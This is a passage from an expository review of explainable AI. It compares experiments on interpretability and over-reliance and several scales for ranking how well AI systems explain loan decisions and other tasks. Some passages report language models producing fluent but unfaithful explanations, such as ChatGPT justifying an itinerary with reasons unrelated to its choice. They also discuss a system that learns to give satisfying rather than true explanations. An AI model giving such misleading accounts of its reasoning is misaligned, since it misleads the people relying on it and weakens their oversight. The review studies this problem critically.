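where *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of concepts available and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. There are 1,024 sets of two rules, about a million sets of four and about 34 billion sets of seven. Judging by how players described their strategies, the online group could cope with two rules and a small group of students with four. Winning in three moves takes seven.

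The other limit is on the effort of using a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. A rule can help only if using it takes less effort than working out the move from the basic rules of the game. The advice for winning in one move amounts to "make the move that wins", which saves no effort. For a win in two, players learn to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent none, which saves them from looking ahead.

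The theory fits the results well, but the researchers estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same players whose scores they were explaining. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, possibly because adults already played well and schoolchildren had too much to take in. The cognitive window is therefore plausible but has little independent support. If it applies to lending, a bank that sent applicants a full account of a large decision tree could leave them knowing less about what to change than before.

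People had to write the templates for these explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, by choosing tests that evenly divide the parts that might be faulty. If there are eight such parts, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, but a test that splits them one and seven provides only 0.54 bits. A program learned this strategy, several language models explained it in English, and other models helped to pick the best explanations.

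The researchers analysed data from 144 people who studied with the models' explanations, short explanations by experts, or neither. They found no significant difference between the groups, either on circuits or on two related problems with water pipes and ordered lists. In a follow-up analysis of the 56 people who had started well, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

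The judging models had rated the longer, machine-written explanations above templates written by people, which had helped people learn in earlier studies. Their instructions called for higher scores for depth and detail, which may be what made the explanations hard to learn from. A lender that had one language model write its letters and another grade them could make the same mistake.

### Seeing a model and missing its errors

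*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect their answers.

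In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. This supports the common belief that short, visible formulas are easy to simulate. But they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature black box. On average, everyone would have done better by accepting the model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment replicated these results with prices closer to the American average.

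The later experiments suggest that the visible weights gave people too much to look at. When participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The eight-feature model with visible weights produced the worst results on several measures.

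The second lender's formula is about as simple as the two-feature model, so a loan officer could probably learn to predict its decisions. He might still fail to notice that a clerk had typed a debt ratio of 5.0 instead of 0.5. A warning about unusual forms would probably prevent that oversight better than printing the formula beside every application.

### What explanations add to advice

People can gain from an AI system's advice without understanding it, so a fair test of an explanation compares people who get both advice and an explanation with people who get only advice. Early experiments of this kind had mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* lists several in which explanations improved accuracy. The 2025 overview also describes a 2023 stock-trading study in which people were more likely to follow confident but wrong advice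 if the system justified it with similar examples rather than features or rules.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People given both AI advice and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given only the advice by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would beat about 54% of people with advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

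Even that may be an overestimate, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. A lender therefore can't use this evidence to show that one type of explanation leads to better decisions than another.

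The average may be small partly because many explanations give people no useful information they didn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an explanation could improve a decision if somebody made the best possible use of it, and applies this to two earlier experiments. Explanations had reliably helped people detect deceptive text, but had done little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no information that the second group lacked.

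Haag's meta-analysis left out studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. It therefore can't show whether explanations teach people anything, as Michie's criterion requires. Research on this is scarce. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants feedback on the outcomes. Three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed with experience.

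### Fluent explanations and misplaced trust

Language models can write an explanation for any advice, including bad advice. Researchers use *over-reliance* to mean following a system when it is wrong, and several recent experiments measure whether written explanations increase it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only the AI's predictions followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations made people follow the predictions more often overall, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, and people's accuracy did not improve meaningfully.

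*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. If the advice were right in 80 cases out of 100, people would make about 67 good decisions with explanations and 64 without. The improvement comes from following correct advice more often, since people became no better at spotting wrong advice.

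The form of the explanation also matters. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance but highlighting the relevant text did not. Experience helped only to a limited extent. When shown both highlighting and reasoning, tutors went wrong in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 84% for people recruited online. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying more on the AI, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These links were fairly weak, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more likely to read its explanations.

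Showing people a model's reasoning doesn't ensure that they check it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of thought and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an AI agent doing tasks on a computer, and six accepted a wrong result because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable.

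Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked whether a better layout would help. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats, put one error into some of the examples, and asked 50 people to find it. The results for three of the formats were:

| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
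|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. Participants also named the series of smaller problems most often as the best format for locating errors, although it caused the most false alarms. The sample was small, and the researchers could insert factual errors into only two of the six formats, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, a lender would be unwise to choose its explanation format by asking staff which one they like.

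### The evidence for each level

An opaque system can be useful to a loan officer, since most of the benefit in Haag's meta-analysis came from the advice itself. Adding an explanation may even make the system's errors harder to notice. But this doesn't help a refused applicant, who isn't using the advice to make a decision and needs to know what to change.

Evidence suggests that a short, visible formula helps people predict what an interpretable model will do, as a loan applicant must when she looks for a change that would get her the loan. This doesn't mean the formula helps a loan officer catch mistakes, and the advantage in prediction can disappear when the formula has eight features. Advocates of interpretable systems usually claim more than this evidence supports.

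The experiment with unnamed predicates suggests that the choice of words matters in comprehensible systems. "Debt ratio" means something to most applicants, but a label that the network's developers made up may not. The evidence that such symbols improve decisions is weak, whichever method produces them.

Explanatory systems have the greatest potential both to help people understand and to mislead them. Learned rules taught students something they couldn't work out alone. No study described here shows this for a heatmap or a list of attributions. But written reasoning can persuade people to accept wrong answers. A test of the fourth lender's letters should therefore include cases its system got wrong and measure how often loan officers notice.

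Almost all these experiments studied people who use a system to do a task, and few studied people who, like the applicant, are subject to a decision made by someone else's system.

### Whether one measure could rank all four lenders

Muggleton and colleagues designed their measure for logic programs, but the same test works for anything a person can study. Researchers could give four groups of people the same past decisions and assign each group a different lender. The first group would get nothing more, the second would also get its lender's formula, the third a few words from its lender about each case, and the fourth its lender's letters. Each group would then predict its lender's decisions on new forms. If the lenders' decisions were equally hard to predict from past cases alone, researchers could use the scores to place all four levels on one scale.

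That scale would measure only prediction. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, the two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, but people corrected the strangest price better when the same model was shown as a black box. A high score also wouldn't show that an explanation was faithful, because a false letter can lead to correct predictions.

A questionnaire would be easier to run, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops one about how predictable a system seems to its users. But Lim and colleagues found that people's opinions of a format were a poor guide to how well they used it, which is a reason not to use such ratings alone.

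The approach in *Explanations are a Means to an End* is more promising because it measures explanations by how much they can improve a decision. Somebody first has to specify the decision and what counts as a good result. A bank could calculate the value of each lender's explanations for an officer who wants to catch typing errors, and then for an applicant who wants to be accepted next year. The four lenders might well rank differently for each person.

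## Other scales of explanation

Doran and colleagues' scheme is one of several for sorting AI systems by the explanations they give. On some scales, a system ranks higher if it offers more kinds of explanation, and higher still if it can hold a conversation. On others, it ranks higher if it discloses more about itself, or if it gives reasons that refer to goals and other people's beliefs. A system near the top of one scale can be near the bottom of another.

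### Scales that end in conversation

Atakishiyev and colleagues modelled their scale on the levels of automated driving, which run from no automation to a car that drives itself. Each step adds a component:

- **Level 0:** the system gives no explanation.
- **Level 1:** it gives one type of explanation, such as a heatmap.
- **Level 2:** it adds another type, such as a sentence beside the heatmap, for people who can't make sense of the first.
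- **Level 3:** it chooses an explanation to suit what the person knows, so a therapist gets medical detail and a patient gets plain language.
- **Level 4:** it holds a conversation, in which the person can ask about anything that is still unclear.

In 2020, they placed LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM at level 1 and knew of only a few methods at level 2. They knew of no system at levels 3 or 4, although some researchers had sketched how one might work.

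The comparison with driving is loose. The driving levels measure only how much a person still has to do, while the explanation levels add separate components, and a system can have a later component without an earlier one. For example, MYCIN was interactive in the 1970s because it answered "WHY" and "HOW" questions, but it printed the same rules for everyone, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

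Atakishiyev and colleagues warn against assuming that a system with dialogue is better than one without, though they also expect higher levels to be better by some measure. The warning seems wiser than the expectation. Adding written reasoning to highlighted text would move a system from level 1 to level 2, but in the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people rely on wrong advice more often.

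Their finding about levels 3 and 4 is now out of date. Zhang and colleagues, who built the conversational system EMCEE, describe earlier dialogue systems that helped people understand models that predict diabetes, rearrest and loan default, but in 2025 they still considered the field at an early stage. Xuan and colleagues use conversation to correct misreadings like those they found in their interviews. They also cite LLMCheckup, which lets people question a language model using interpretability tools, and ECHO, which connects a conversational language model to tools. *Explanations as Dialogues* is a 2026 paper on adapting such conversations to their users. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT also change their vocabulary for a patient or a therapist and answer follow-up questions, which is most of what levels 3 and 4 require.

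In *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (2021), Klein, Hoffman and Mueller proposed a scale for judging how well an AI system helps people explain it to themselves. The scale grew out of discussions with developers in an XAI programme run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), which they wrote with two colleagues, gives a revised version with seven levels above zero. The loan examples here are invented.

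| Level | What the system offers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | "Refused" |
| 1 | Features it looked at | "Debt ratio, missed payments" |
| 2 | Cases it got right | A borrower it rated as risky, who defaulted |
| 3 | Cases it got wrong | A borrower it rated as safe, who defaulted |
| 4 | How it decides | A rule about debts and missed payments |
| 5 | Why it got cases wrong | The form doesn't ask about job security |
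| 6 | A way to explore changes | A form the applicant can alter and resubmit |
| 7 | Adaptation on both sides | Feedback from a loan officer improves the system's later explanations |

A system's score is the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if the explanation skips lower levels. This produced some odd scores among the 34 systems the researchers rated. One got level 6 for sentences telling a refused borrower what income would have been enough. The apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got level 1, although its participants could see every weight in a two-feature model. Level 4 seems fairer, because a visible formula shows how a model decides.

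The levels are also hard to apply consistently. The first two scorers agreed on only about half the systems. After a third person joined, the team discussed the disputed cases, rewrote some of the definitions, and reached full agreement. Another team might well give different scores.

### Reasons that refer to goals and other minds

*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) adapts its levels from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that calls out at the sight of a snake may simply be reacting. If it heads for a patch of colour in the trees because it wants fruit, an explanation has to include that desire. If it sees a zookeeper with a bucket and concludes that he intends to feed it, the explanation has to include the keeper's intentions too.

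Their main example is a self-driving car. They refer to an accident in which a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, and list explanations that such a car might give:

- **Reactive:** it did not recognize a person pushing a bicycle.
- **Disposition:** it wanted to stay in the right lane because its exit was approaching.
- **Social:** it believed that the pedestrian was giving way.
- **Cultural:** it believed that it had the right of way and that the pedestrian would expect it to continue.

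A reactive explanation covers only the system's response to its immediate inputs. A disposition explanation adds the system's goals and beliefs, a social one adds its model of what others are thinking, and a cultural one adds what it thinks others expect of it. Dazeley and colleagues also describe a *meta-explanation*, which can accompany any of these and describes how the system produced the explanation. For example, the car might describe how it concluded that the pedestrian was giving way.

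They don't suggest that any of these was the real cause. According to the preliminary findings they cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was not enabled, to prevent erratic driving. None of the four explanations includes that setting, so an investigator who received all of them would still have missed it.

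A system's place on this scale depends heavily on the kind of decision it makes. The lender's network has no model of what the applicant is thinking, and Dazeley and colleagues say that asking about the motives of such a predictive system would be largely meaningless. Its explanations therefore stay at the reactive level, however good they are. Dazeley and colleagues still consider reactive explanations the foundation for the others, and possibly among the most valuable.

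### Disclosing a decision and clarifying it

Verhagen and colleagues sort systems into three classes. A system is incomprehensible if it reveals nothing about itself. It is interpretable if it discloses its decisions, goals or other relevant facts, and understandable if it clarifies how those facts are related.

In one example, a robot and a person are searching a collapsed house. The robot says they should search the kitchen. The person can guess that it has detected something urgent, but has to work out the reason alone. If the robot adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, it clarifies the decision and the person no longer has to guess.

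On this view, understanding requires interpretation, because a system can clarify only what it has disclosed. In the 2017 scheme the two are independent, since "interpretable" means that a system's workings are visible. Neither of the robot's statements shows how it turns sensor readings into decisions, so Doran and colleagues would call the robot comprehensible but not interpretable.

The two schemes also treat the MELD liver score differently. Doctors can follow the formula, so it is interpretable under both. But Verhagen and colleagues would presumably not call it fully understandable without an account of why women get 1.33 extra points. Doran and colleagues' interpretable level doesn't require such an account.

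The newer definition suits a rescue team, because the person can act on a disclosed plan before hearing the reason for it, for example by sending the robot to the basement instead. It suits the loan applicant less well, because decisions are among the things a system can disclose, so even the first lender's one-word refusal would count as some progress towards being interpretable. But the definition has the advantage of covering *outward* facts, such as intended users and design choices, which would include the decision to leave the Uber car's emergency braking off.

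Verhagen and colleagues (2021) expect people to learn more about a system from clarification than from disclosure alone, and expect that knowledge to improve teamwork. As future work, they propose testing the first claim by pausing a simulated rescue at random moments and asking people what the robot is doing and why.

### A separate scale for each audience

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard.

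For users, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* summarizes the final levels as follows:

- **0:** no transparency.
- **1:** information on how the system works in general.
- **2:** the same information in interactive form.
- **3:** answers to "why?" about particular cases.
- **4:** answers to "what if?"
- **5:** continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

Accident investigators need records more than conversation. In the draft, a robot reaches level 1 for investigators if it has a device that records the events around an accident. Level 2 requires a timed log of the robot's inputs, commands and actions. Level 3 adds its main decisions and a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. These levels are cumulative, but the levels for users are not, so a designer could provide users with an interactive guide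 without a written manual.

Designers can choose different levels for different audiences instead of aiming for level 5 for all of them. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company decides that users need a manual and an interactive guide but no "why?" function, since the robot does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds. It chooses level 3 for accident investigators and level 4 for lawyers. Designers should base these choices on an assessment of the harm that the system could do.

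Only this scale scores different audiences separately, but the loan applicant fits none of its groups well. The loan officer is the system's user, and the applicant is probably closest to a member of the public. In the draft, the scale for the public starts with the system identifying itself as a machine and continues with warnings and information about the data it collects. A lender could therefore reach level 4 for its own staff without telling the applicant why she was refused.

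### One assistant on every scale

Suppose a lender gives ChatGPT its lending policy and the applicant's form, lets it decide, and then lets the applicant question it. The table compares ChatGPT with the second lender's printed formula. The placements follow the wording of each scale, and some are debatable.

| Scale | What moves a system up | ChatGPT | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | Visible workings, or symbols and then reasoning | Comprehensible; explanatory only if its stated reasoning accounts for the decision | Interpretable |
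| Atakishiyev and colleagues | More types of explanation, then fit to the person, then conversation | 4 | 1 |
| Klein and colleagues | More help in working out how the system behaves | 6, or 7 if feedback within a conversation counts | 1 or 4, depending on the scorer |
| Dazeley and colleagues | Reasons that draw on goals, then on other minds | Can write explanations of every kind | Reactive |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Disclosure, then clarification | Understandable, if its reasons are true | Interpretable |
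| IEEE 7001, for users | More kinds of question answered, then adaptation | 4 or 5, if its answers are honest | 1 |

ChatGPT scores higher on all three numbered scales, but the applicant can't see any of its calculation. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights, and she could do little with them if it did. She could ask ChatGPT about her postcode repeatedly and get a clear answer each time without learning whether it affected the decision. The formula can't answer questions, but she can see that it gives her postcode a weight of zero.

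The rankings differ because the scales measure different things. One is access, meaning how much of the system's workings a person can see. Doran and colleagues' interpretable level depends on access, as do the logs for accident investigators. Another is the content of the explanation, such as a list of features, a rule or a belief about a pedestrian. Dazeley and colleagues rank explanations by content, as do the first five levels of the scorecard. Atakishiyev and colleagues' third level concerns how well the explanation fits the person, and their fourth adds interaction.

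Readers can't tell from a single number which of these a system has. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) partly avoids this problem by separating how much detail a robot gives about what it is doing from whether it justifies its decision. Combining the two properties gives four levels. Two of them are called "medium", one with detail but no justification and the other with justification but no detail, so neither ranks above the other.

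### Scales that don't check for truth

A lender could raise its score on most of these scales by attaching a fluent language model to its network, even if the model's explanations were made up. Atakishiyev and colleagues call a factually wrong explanation "obviously inappropriate", but their scale does not place a system higher for giving true explanations. Verhagen and colleagues call a system *verifiable* if people can check that its reasons make sense and sound valid, which tests plausibility rather than truth.

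The scorecard has the same gap. One of the 34 systems gave written reasons for the moves of a program playing the video game Frogger. The system got level 4, the level for showing how a system decides, although its reasons did not describe how the program worked. The researchers also gave level 2 to a set of heatmaps from Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper, even though the set included the output of an edge detector and some heatmap methods had failed that paper's checks.

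Dazeley and colleagues take the problem more seriously, warning that a system rewarded for satisfying people may learn to give satisfying explanations instead of true ones, and that an explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. They propose adding a meta-explanation, which describes how the system produced its explanation. They expect it to be accurate because it describes that process directly and is separate from the system's learning and rewards. This could work for a program that prints a log of its steps. But if someone asks a language model how it arrived at its explanation, the answer is more generated text and needs the same checks as the original explanation.

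IEEE 7001 comes closer to requiring explanations to be true. In the draft, information counts as transparency only if it is honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. But an assessor decides whether a system has reached a level by checking whether it has the required feature, and a system can have a "why?" button that gives false answers.

The clearest exception is the scoresheet in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, which has no overall number. Under *veracity*, the assessor rates the reliability of the system's explanations as low or high and records what the developers did to ensure it. One suggested check is to find two situations where the system acts differently, then see whether its explanation for the first mentions only facts that are also true of the second. The false loan letter would fail this check, as it failed the postcode test.

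The paper applies the scoresheet to six systems, including ChatGPT as a travel adviser. ChatGPT answered many kinds of question automatically, but the paper found no information about steps to make its explanations match its real reasons. When asked why it had left a certain café out of an itinerary for Wellington, ChatGPT listed reasons to go there. A planning program for a service robot had nearly the opposite profile. Its explanations were reliable because they came from a log of what it had done and why, but its developers had to assemble them by hand.

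Only its developers had used the scoresheet when they published it, so it is unclear whether other people would fill it in the same way. Its two reliability ratings are also coarse. A lender whose letters were true in 95% of cases and one whose letters were true in 70% might both choose "high", unless the customer had said beforehand how many false letters it would accept.
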